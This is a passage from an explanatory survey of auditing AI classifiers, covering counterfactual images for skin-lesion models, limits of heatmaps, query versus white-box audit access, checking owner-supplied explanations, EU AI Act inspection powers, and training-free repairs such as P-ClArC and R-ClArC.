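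Zimmermann and colleagues call this high robustness, and the scores did mostly stay close together, but that may not be robust enough for a patient whose result depends on which picture the doctor submits. An auditor can use the figure as a baseline. If ink had changed 8% of the answers, that would be hard to tell from the effect of taking a second photograph, but a rise from 16% to 54% is too large to explain that way. The test offers few clues about why the answers change, because the changes were about as common at every zoom and rotation.

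Other researchers test products in the settings where patients will encounter them. For *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) tested one in Australian primary care clinics.

### How to make a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is an altered copy of a real image that gets a different answer from the classifier. A photograph with a grey patch over the mole might qualify, but it looks like nothing a doctor would ever submit. A generative network can make more realistic ones. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this approach to audit five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes. (The journal *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes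 of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).)

They adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It trains a network called the generator, G, to repaint photographs for one particular classifier, f:

1. Divide the classifier's output into ten ranges, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, where 1 means "certainly malignant".
2. Give the generator a photograph x and a target range c. It paints a new version, G(x, c).
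3. Run the classifier on the new version. Penalise the generator if f(G(x, c)) is far from the middle of the target range, which is 0.95 for the highest range.
4. Give the new version to a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Penalise the generator if the discriminator succeeds.
5. Ask the generator to turn the new version back into the original. Penalise it for any difference between the result and x, which keeps the new version close to the photograph.
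6. Repeat this many times over the whole collection. Then paint a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph and compare the two.

The auditor sets the weight of each penalty. The method's inventors suggested a weight of 100 for the penalty in step 5, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 so that people could see the differences. The size of a change in these pictures therefore depends partly on these weights.

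The new method also changes step 4. In the original method, the discriminator compares a "malignant" version only with real photographs that the classifier labels malignant. Suppose many of those photographs contain a ruler, but the classifier ignores rulers. The generator would still learn to add rulers, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that they affect the classifier's output. In the new method, the discriminator compares the generated image with real photographs of all kinds, so training doesn't reward the generator for adding a ruler that the classifier ignores.

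Comparing two generated images, instead of one generated image and the original, also keeps auditors from mistaking the generator's side effects for features the classifier responds to. For example, if the generator slightly blurs every image, both versions are blurred, so auditors won't conclude from the comparison that the classifier responds to blur.

A heatmap that is bright over a mole doesn't show whether the classifier responds to how dark the mole is, how many colours it has or how irregular its pattern is, because all three are in the same place. A pair of counterfactual images can be more specific, for example by showing a visibly darker mole in the malignant version. It can also show a change that has no particular location, such as a pink tint over the whole photograph.

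### What the dermatologists saw

DeGrave and colleagues had white-box access to all five classifiers without vendors' cooperation. Two were consumer phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, whose weights the auditors found by unzipping the installation files. The third, ModelDerm, came from academic researchers who had published the weights of a 2018 version. A later version had European approval, but its owners declined to share the weights because they planned to sell it. The last two were a reconstruction of a famous research model and a smaller imitation of a competition winner. Other developers also refused to share their models, so the audit covered products that people can download but not the approved version of ModelDerm.

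The auditors trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two collections of photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. The auditors kept 192 photographs for which every classifier's pair of images looked realistic and got opposite answers, which gave 960 pairs. Without knowing which image was the "malignant" one, two dermatologists judged which looked more like melanoma and listed the differences, at first in their own words and later mostly from a list based on those answers. They needed about half an hour for 20 pairs, so all 960 would have taken each of them about 24 hours.

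The most common difference, which the dermatologists noted in most of the pairs, was a darker lesion. Darker lesions usually made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant", and doctors also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. The exception was ModelDerm, which was less likely to predict "malignant" for darker lesions in dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm had never been trained on such images.

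The classifiers also responded to features outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots and skin texture. Scanoma misclassified one benign lesion as a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. In ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion made all five classifiers more likely to predict "malignant". This effect appeared most often in the image pairs for the imitation of the competition winner, which was trained only on images of light skin. The classifiers could therefore give more false alarms for people with dark skin, but the generators may have failed to separate skin tone from lighting, and the images don't show which one matters.

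The auditors confirmed one of these findings with an intervention test, changing the colour balance of 20,260 photographs and running the classifiers again. The reconstructed research model classified more of the pinker photographs as benign, while Scanoma classified more of them as malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The auditors couldn't test most of the other features this way, because no editing tool can reliably add a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. The findings about those features depend on the generators having worked as intended.

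In *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2024), the audit's co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that hair might have affected the apps' answers because a training set contained many melanomas on hairy skin. But in dermoscopic images, hair usually made the answer more benign, so if the training data are the cause, they may often have had the opposite pattern, with hair more common around benign lesions. Someone with the apps' training images could check by counting how often hair appears with each diagnosis. Daneshjou says that findings like these give developers a chance to correct their models, though the auditors themselves could only publish them.

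This method suits a research group better than a hospital because it needs the classifier's gradients, a collection of images, a lot of computing time and experts with patience. It also reveals little about features that are rare in the collection, and experts can only report differences they can see and describe.

Newer methods use diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* applies one to eye images. Experts couldn't tell the generated colour photographs of the retina from real ones, but they recognised some of the generated cross-sectional scans as artificial. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* tests its altered tissue images on three other classifiers, whose predictions shifted in the same direction. This makes it less likely that the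 changes exploit a quirk of one network, but all four classifiers could have learned the same shortcut.

### Features that nobody can name

Predicting a patient's race is the hardest known case for explanation methods in medical imaging. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans with high accuracy, which radiologists can't do. DeGrave writes that the search for confounders found no clear basis for this ability.

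Heatmaps didn't show how the networks recognised race either. The networks could still do it from only one part of the image, or from a version so heavily filtered that people could hardly see a body in it. If the information is spread across the whole image, a heatmap can't single out one region as its source.

This matters for an auditor because a diagnostic classifier could use the same information without anyone noticing. A network's ability to learn to recognise race doesn't prove that a pneumonia classifier uses race, just as with sex and COVID-19. But an auditor can't rule it out just because the maps show nothing suspicious. Comparing error rates between racial groups is a better test here, and it requires only outputs, correct diagnoses and a record of each patient's race.

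### The argument for validation instead

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make the best-known case against relying on explanations in medicine. They argue that a doctor can't safely use a heatmap to decide whether to trust a model's answer about one patient. Like Rudin, they object that a heatmap shows only which part of the image influenced the answer, and they add that doctors tend to assume the network found there what a doctor would have found. They recommend thorough testing inside and outside the hospital, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

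They object mainly to explanations of individual decisions. They accept that the same methods can help developers and auditors look for general problems in a model, which is the use discussed here, so they disagree less with the dermatology audit than their title suggests. They do disagree with DeGrave and colleagues, who concluded from the COVID-19 networks that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical deployment.

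The Epic sepsis model is not an image classifier, but it is a good example in support of Ghassemi and colleagues' position. It uses patients' records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals had it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in the vendor's documents. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays.

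A hospital could see from the test results, without an explanation, that the product was failing, and could reasonably switch it off the same day. Explanations would still be useful to the radiologists if their X-ray classifier passed the same kind of test, because it might have passed by using the tag.

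## What access auditors get, and whether they can check the explanations they are given

Researchers at the University of Michigan needed only the Epic sepsis model's scores and patients' records to show that it performed poorly. Auditors and people who study audits disagree about whether auditors generally need more access than that.

### Five limits of querying

Casper and colleagues argue that they do. They list five weaknesses of audits that rely on query access:

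1. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers.
2. Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a model and the filter on its answers.
3. Results depend on the inputs that the auditor happens to choose. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.
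4. Explanation methods that use only queries are often unreliable.
5. Auditors learn little about how to fix the faults they find.

With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make a model fail. They can also examine activations, which sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Such evidence is hard to get from queries. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for examples. With activations, the auditor can also train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

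Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect, and a classifier may fail only because it was too weak. A successful classifier doesn't prove much either, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use for its task, as with race in medical images.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. If they can read the developer's internal test reports, they can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. With access to the training data, they can find problems directly. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

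Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers, through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work at the developer's offices. On-site inspection has precedents in more dangerous industries. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Companies have still resisted. When Google lobbied the EU over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it said that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

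### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil audits algorithms for companies and regulators. She answers all five points on her blog, in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

O'Neil says she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how an algorithm treated actual people. She agrees that queries don't show which component failed or how to repair it, but she thinks an auditor's job is only to determine whether something is going wrong, for instance whether a system treats Black patients badly. She thinks someone else should find the cause, because auditors who were also paid to make repairs would have an incentive to find problems they could fix.

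She doesn't mind if a model's reasoning is flawed, as long as the model consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. She agrees that explanations are unreliable, but concludes that auditors should stop asking for them.

Her point about repairs seems right, although it's less helpful to the hospital, which has nobody to hand the problem to. The appeal to historical data is weaker, because a new product has no history and even a long record may not include the unusual input that causes a serious failure.

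Historical records also go beyond query access. Casper and colleagues count such deployment records as outside-the-box access. O'Neil can use them because companies provide them or because a regulator insists. The two sides therefore disagree less about queries than the papers' titles suggest, since neither thinks an auditor should have to rely on queries alone.

### A model that passes until a feature disappears

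An invented example shows what each approach can miss. A lender's model approves people who have either a long credit history or a good record with a local credit union, which shares its records with the lender under a contract. For simplicity, suppose that these are exactly the people who would repay a loan. There are 1,000 applicants in each of two groups:

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
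| Long credit history | 600 | 300 |
| Short history, good credit-union record | 0 | 300 |
| Neither | 400 | 400 |
| **Approved today** | 600 | 600 |
| **Approved without credit-union records** | 600 | 300 |

Today the model approves 60% of each group and makes no mistakes, so it passes any comparison of approval rates or error rates. If the contract ends, it will refuse 300 people in group B who would have repaid, and no additional people in group A.

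An audit of historical records can't reveal this by comparing the groups, because the lender had the credit-union records throughout. Repeating the audit monthly would catch the problem, but only after the lender had refused some of those people. A reply in the comments on O'Neil's post says that every system needs constant monitoring because "things change in weird ways". Monitoring may be good enough for a loan decision, which the lender can reconsider, but it's much less satisfactory for a missed pneumonia.

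But the example doesn't show that auditors need the weights, because someone with query access could blank the credit-union field in all 2,000 applications and resubmit them. The answer would change for 300 people, all in group B. If the form had 30 fields, blanking each one in turn would take 60,000 queries, which is feasible for a lending model. Weights would help more with images or text, where there's no list of fields to work through.

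No query can show that the contract ends in March. An auditor would learn that from the lender's paperwork, so outside-the-box access matters most here.

O'Neil could fairly reply that the model isn't harming anyone yet, and that an auditor who says so is correct. Her approach suits audits of how a system has treated people, such as New York City's yearly tests of hiring tools. Casper and colleagues' approach suits audits of what a model might do in circumstances that haven't occurred, such as whether it could help someone commit a crime. It also suits checking whether a model follows rules about which features it may use, although querying the model can be enough when the inputs form a short table.

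Casper and colleagues also recommend that every audit report state what access the auditors had. This is easy to accept whichever side is right, because what "the model passed" means depends on whether the auditors could run the lending model with a field missing or saw only last year's decisions.

### When the owner supplies the explanation

In all these cases the auditors run their own tests. Often, though, the model's owner supplies the explanation, and the recipient has to decide whether to believe it.

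*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, where everybody wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the two sides want different things. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative situation, but a bank that refuses a loan has little reason to give the applicant an explanation that would help in a discrimination case. Researchers have shown repeatedly that model owners can make explanations look harmless.

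Bordt and colleagues' argument holds even if the bank is honest. People want explanations so that they can contest a decision or do better next time, and only a true explanation is useful for either. But there is usually no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. Explanation methods rest on different plausible assumptions and can give quite different answers. An applicant who receives one of these answers can't show that it's the wrong one.

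The German Credit dataset has 20 facts about each borrower. With an ordinary black-box model, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, of the form "you would have received the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher". In an example with breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. A patient who saw one of these explanations would have trouble telling whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

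Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner would have to query the bank's model to make even the most basic check of the explanations given to the applicant, which is whether they have anything to do with the model. An examiner who can do that should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could check that the bank had implemented its explanation method sensibly, but not that the explanation was the correct one.

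This is a strong argument against relying on the owner's explanations, but it doesn't apply to explanations that examiners produce themselves. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and say the important thing is that the examiner designs and runs them. They also recommend explanations for debugging.

They count most medical products as cooperative, since a company that makes software for detecting skin cancer will want to work closely with doctors. The hospital's vendor may not fit that description. Both sides want accurate diagnoses, but the vendor could lose the contract if the radiologists discover that the classifier relies on tags, so their interests conflict over whether an explanation should reveal that flaw.

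### Checking one explanation from a distance

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer. Suppose a bouncer illegally turns people away because of their skin colour, but tells one man that the problem is his white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes, so the explanation fits everything he can see. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect such a lie from a single explanation, because an honest bouncer could have given the same one.

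An auditor may be able to catch a false explanation by comparing decisions about more than one person. If a bouncer turns one visitor away for wearing white shoes but admits another who is wearing them, the shoes can't have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan look for what they call an incoherent pair, two people who get different decisions even though they are the same in every feature the service is allowed to use. One such pair proves that the service relies on something else.

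To find out how rare these pairs are, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. They replaced the forbidden features of each of 50 people with those of each of the other 49, which made 2,450 altered profiles, and checked how often the decision changed. It changed in 4.25% of cases on average when they replaced all four features, but in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

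If each test has a probability p of finding an incoherent pair, and the tests are independent, the probability of finding none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one, an auditor needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

That comes to 107 tests for all four features and about 1,700 for sex and marital status alone. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those figures correspond to 99.9%.)

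They conclude that checking remote explanations is hard. This is true for a single applicant, especially since a service can limit how many queries it accepts, but 1,700 queries are not many for a regulator. The low rates may also be partly because these networks didn't depend much on the forbidden features, and a model that relied on them more would be easier to catch. However, finding no incoherent pair doesn't prove that a service's explanations are truthful, because there are far too many possible pairs to test them all.

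The test compares decisions and doesn't use the content of the explanations, which supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to ignore them. The explanations may still have some legal value, because a lender that tells applicants in writing that it ignores age has made a claim that a single pair can disprove.

### How many cases it takes to check many explanations

Suppose a consumer group collects decisions and explanations from thousands of the lender's customers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many it would need to audit the explanations.

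They treat a local explanation as a region around one case and a simple rule for that region. If a lender tells an applicant, "We refuse people who earn under €20,000 and have been in their job for less than a year", the region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the model disagrees with the rule:

L(x) = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in the region around x].

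Here f is the model and g is the rule. If the group finds 50 other applicants who fit the description and the lender approved 10 of them, the group would estimate a local loss of 20%. The group chooses a tolerance, γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of all explanations whose local loss exceeds it.

To do this, it needs other people in the same regions. If a region contains a fraction λ of all applicants, a random sample of n people will include about nλ of them. To find 100 people in the region, on average, the group needs:

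| Share of applicants in the region | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion |

One might hope to get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this doesn't work in general. For any method of auditing, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time, unless the sample is roughly as large as 1/λ, where λ is now the share in the smallest region. They also give a method that works with a sample of about

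1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. ε₁ is the allowed error in the tolerance, and ε₂ is the allowed error in the final estimate. Because this also grows in proportion to 1/λ, the size of the regions is the main thing that decides whether an audit is practical.

The region an explanation applies to can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe artificial data with d features, in which the cases lie on three nested spheres and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. The boundaries between the labels are curved, so a linear explanation is accurate only over a tiny patch. For a case on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or that region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

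They chose this example to make the point, and real data may be easier. They think explanations of images are just as local, because a relevance map for one photograph would hardly help anyone predict a model's answer to another, but they don't measure this. Their framework also leaves out SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. An explanation that passes their check could still mislead people in some other way.

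The result applies to people who receive a random sample of cases, such as the consumer group. An auditor with query access could make up 100 applicants who earn under €20,000 and are new to their jobs, and see what the model does with them. The made-up cases would have to be realistic, and a realistic loan application is easier to invent than a realistic X-ray. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, but leave open what kind.

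The public can check a short rule that covers 5% of applicants. The analysis therefore also suggests that regulators who want explanations that outsiders can verify should probably ask owners for rules like that, instead of a list of feature scores for each person.

### Explanations that auditors compute themselves

The obvious remedy is for auditors to compute the explanations themselves, with a method and inputs they choose, so that the owner can't decide what they see. Methods such as LIME don't require the owner to reveal the model's weights.

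It doesn't make the explanations correct, though. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote both papers on auditing explanations, said that the guarantees for explanation methods hold in simple settings where people hardly need explanations, according to Jessica's report on a statistics blog. One result is that an extension of SHAP, which also scores combinations of features, describes a model exactly if it includes combinations as large as the largest one the model uses. With 20 features there are 20 individual scores and 190 pairs, but over a million combinations in total. A person could read the 20 individual scores, but in a complicated model each of them averages over a huge number of interactions.

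Auditors therefore have to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and check it with an intervention test. They also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. A developer could give them a carefully prepared version and serve customers another, or update the product a week after the audit.

An auditor can check whether the audited copy matches the live service by sending both the same inputs, using an ordinary customer account for the live service. If the two agree on 1,000 random inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of such inputs. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and the auditor would have to repeat the check after each update. The check could also miss a difference that affects only rare cases. Le Merrer and Trédan hope that cryptographic protocols will eventually provide stronger assurance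 by letting a remote service prove that its explanations are honest.

### What the law allows

The EU has the broadest powers over general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to use Article 92 of its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check that its provider obeys the law when other information isn't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can also demand this information from providers, who face fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

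*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the types of access that the European Commission may request. They include queries through an interface, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. The Commission can request any access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for a developer to learn the tests and adjust the model to pass them. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help evaluators confirm that they are testing the model that customers use.

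This is close to what Casper and colleagues asked for. The main omission from the regulation's list is training data, although the list isn't exhaustive. Neither text requires the provider to explain the model's outputs.

The rules are almost the reverse for high-risk systems, which include many tools for employment, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives national authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights, though the authorities keep their general powers to inspect products. The data could show them that a shortcut was available, but they would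 have to run the system to learn whether it uses the shortcut.

Authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation about some high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 77*, as worded before its 2026 amendment, also lets them request technical tests when the documents aren't enough.

There may be little to enforce with these powers for a while, because the same amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other regulated products, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

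The AI Act requires explanations in one situation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the high-risk system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it. This is the adversarial situation Bordt and colleagues warn about, and the person gets no way to check the explanation. A deployer that bought the system from a vendor may not know much about it either.

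| | General-purpose models (Article 92) | High-risk systems (Article 74) | People affected by a decision (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | AI Office and its experts | National authorities | The person concerned |
| Queries | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Weights | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| Source code | Yes | As a last resort | No |
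| Explanation | Not required | Not required | Required from the deployer |

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to have independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much those audits find will depend a good deal on the access auditors get, and Casper and colleagues point out that calls for audits often don't specify this.

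Customers have none of the EU's powers to inspect models. The hospital could report its suspicions to an authority, or ask for better access when it next negotiates with the vendor. A promise to supply counts from the training data, or a copy of the classifier that an outside expert could examine on the vendor's premises, would probably be more useful to the radiologists than relevance maps made by the vendor.

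## Repairing or containing a fault without retraining

Suppose the radiologists have pasted a tag into 400 X-rays and seen the classifier change its answer on 352 of them, so they know it relies on the tag. The vendor could retrain the classifier, but may take months or refuse. In the meantime, people's options depend on whether they can change the network or only the images they send it.

### What the hospital can do with queries alone

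The obvious step is to crop or cover the corner of every X-ray before submitting it. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) tried a similar fix in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, and it worked fairly well. Their network detected blond people in celebrity portraits and treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. When they covered the bottom of each picture, the network found more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties. It found fewer of the blond people wearing hats, probably because their hair showed only in the covered part.

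However, covering the tag doesn't enable a classifier to detect pneumonia from the lungs. If the classifier predicts pneumonia based only on whether there is a tag, covering every tag makes it predict "no pneumonia" for all 2,000 of the hospital's patients. It is still right half the time, but it now misses all 1,000 pneumonia cases.

Covering the tag is more likely to help with a classifier that uses both the tag and the lungs. It will still make the scores too low, because the classifier learned from the vendor's images that patients without a tag are usually healthy. Since the hospital receives a score between 0 and 1, it can use covered X-rays with known diagnoses to choose a lower cut-off for "pneumonia".

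The hospital could also restrict the classifier to X-rays from its fixed machine. None of these X-rays has a tag, so the tag can't explain why one patient scores higher than another. The radiologists should first measure accuracy within this group, where a rule based only on the tag would classify just 500 of 1,000 patients correctly. If the classifier does well there, they can keep it for those patients and read the portable X-rays without it.

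Another option is to submit every X-ray twice, with and without a tag, and send it to a radiologist if the classifier's two answers differ. If they differ for 300 of the 2,000 patients, the classifier can still help with the other 1,700. If the classifier relied only on the tag, the answers would differ for all 2,000, and the hospital would be paying for a product it could never use. Matching answers show that the tag made no difference, but they could both be wrong.

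The hospital can also use the same pairs for monitoring. Each month and after every vendor update, it can record how often the answers differ, and the accuracy for tagged and untagged patients separately. Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign because it would rise if technicians began keeping the portable machine for the sickest patients.

The hospital should also send the pairs to the vendor, which can use them to reproduce the fault, look for its source in the training images and warn other customers. If the classifier does little better than chance once the tag is covered, the hospital should stop using it. It can then paste a tag into last year's "no pneumonia" X-rays, resubmit them, and have radiologists reread those whose answers change, because the missing tag decided the original answer.

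### Removing a direction from the network

Someone with the weights can try to remove the tag's influence inside the network. Anders and colleagues, who ranked ImageNet classes by how distinctly their relevance maps clustered, also developed a repair called projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). It works like this:

1. Choose a layer and find the artifact's direction in its activations, as TCAV does, using images of one class with and without the artifact. Scale the direction to length 1 and call it v.
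2. Average the activations of the clean images to get a reference point, z.
3. Insert a new layer that replaces each set of activations, h, with

h′ = h − v(v·(h − z)).

Suppose the chosen layer has two units, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 2), and an X-ray with a tag gives h = (5, 10). The difference h − z is (4, 8), and its component along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.8. This is how much further the X-ray lies in the tag's direction than the average clean one. Subtracting 8.8v, or (5.28, 7.04), from h gives h′ = (−0.28, 2.96). The component along v is now 2.2, the same as for the average clean X-ray, and the component at right angles to v hasn't changed.

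The new layer sets the value along this direction to 2.2 for every image, including clean ones. If the direction represents only the tag, clean images already have a value of about 2.2 and hardly change. But a clean X-ray with h = (3, 2) has a value of 3.4, and the layer changes h to (2.28, 1.04). If the extra 1.2 came from a cloudy patch in the lung, the repair has removed evidence of disease.

Anders and colleagues tried P-ClArC on their skin-lesion network, which took colourful band-aids as a sign of a harmless mole. Pushing every photograph's activations in the band-aid direction in one of the middle layers lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC restored it to 0.96. This recovery is limited evidence that the repair works, because the test adds the same direction that the repair removes. Anders and colleagues say that such a test isn't enough,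 so they also looked at relevance maps of photographs with real band-aids. A repair in a deeper layer reduced the relevance of the band-aids and increased that of the moles, whereas the repair in the middle layer reduced the relevance of both the band-aids and some of the moles.

The examples used to find the direction matter a great deal. Some ImageNet photographs of stoles have rounded corners, and all of these show the same person in the same blue stole. When Anders and colleagues tried to remove the corners' influence in a deep layer, relevance decreased on the stole and increased on the corners.

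A similar problem arose with a network that classified faces as male or female and treated shirt collars as a sign of "male". The collar direction came from pictures of men only, and it seems to have included uncovered ears as well. The repair corrected 8.4% of the network's mistakes on men and 3.1% of its mistakes on women. It also made the network misclassify 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women it had previously classified correctly. Because the network had classified 94% of the faces correctly before the repair, the new mistakes outnumbered the corrections.

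P-ClArC can also shift scores the same way covering the tag does. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that it needs no further training when the artifact appears in only one class, as the band-aids do. Otherwise, whether it needs further training depends on what the network has learned. The vendor's tags appear in both classes, and its classifier treats an untagged patient as probably healthy. Moving every X-ray to the untagged average would therefore produce too many "no pneumonia" answers. The vendor could choose a reference point between the tagged and untagged averages, or retrain the layers after the layer P-ClArC adds.

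### Correcting only some images

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, found that P-ClArC can badly harm a model's predictions on clean images. In a skin-lesion network, the direction for bright reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. A feature can also be misleading for one class and useful for another. For example, a model should use stripes on an animal to identify a zebra, but it shouldn't use stripes on a hurdle to identify a horse.

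R-ClArC (the R is for "reactive") applies the correction only when some condition holds, such as when the network has predicted a class associated with the artifact or a small classifier has detected the artifact in the activations. An expert could also trigger the correction by hand.

They compared the methods on skin lesions, correcting for band-aids, skin markers and reflections. For one test, they pasted a reflection onto every image. These are the accuracies for two common types of network:

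| Correction | ResNet18, clean images | ResNet18, pasted reflections | VGG-16, clean images | VGG-16, pasted reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 50.1% | 79.5% | 20.1% |
| P-ClArC | 61.0% | 45.1% | 63.8% | 56.8% |
| R-ClArC, by predicted class | 83.3% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 47.7% |
| R-ClArC, by detected artifact | 83.0% | 46.2% | 79.2% | 27.6% |

R-ClArC clearly protects clean images, but it is less certain that it repairs the fault. With VGG-16, correcting only when the detector found an artifact lost most of P-ClArC's benefit, and Bareeva and colleagues say that such conditions sometimes fail to trigger a needed correction. Using the predicted class as the condition worked better on the pasted reflections for both networks.

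A third network, EfficientNet-B0, fell from 83.9% to 58.9% accuracy on photographs with real artifacts when R-ClArC required both conditions. A successful repair should cause some loss, because the artifacts had been helping the network guess the label, but the patients in those photographs would still get less accurate results.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes other edits that need no training. SpuFix finds a spurious component in the activations and sets its value to zero whenever it is positive, so the artifact can count against a class but never for it. LEACE removes a concept from every layer while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper warns that all such edits can cause "collateral damage" to clean images.

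### Weakening what the user's examples don't need

P-ClArC and R-ClArC address faults that someone has already found. Linhardt and colleagues instead consider a user who has a third party's model but not its training data, and who has found nothing wrong. The model may still rely on an artifact that the user's own images don't contain, in which case no explanation of its predictions on those images could reveal the fault.

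Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), starts with images that the model classifies correctly and for which the user accepts the explanation. It tries to preserve those explanations while making the model less sensitive to everything else. With some simplifying assumptions, this means choosing each weight w to minimise

E[a²](w − w_old)² + λw².

Here a is the activation that the weight multiplies, E is the average over the user's images, and λ sets how strongly to prune. The solution is

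w = w_old · E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ).

Suppose λ is 1. A unit that responds to horses might have an average squared activation of 9 on the user's photographs, so its weights keep 90% of their size. A unit that responds to source tags might average only 0.01, because the user has no photographs with tags, so its weights keep about 1%. If a tag later appears and this unit's activation is 5, the unit will have about the same effect as an activation of 0.05 had before the weights were shrunk.

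One unit can respond to both horses and tags, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, prunes directions instead of single units. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which activations vary most across the user's images, and weakens the others.

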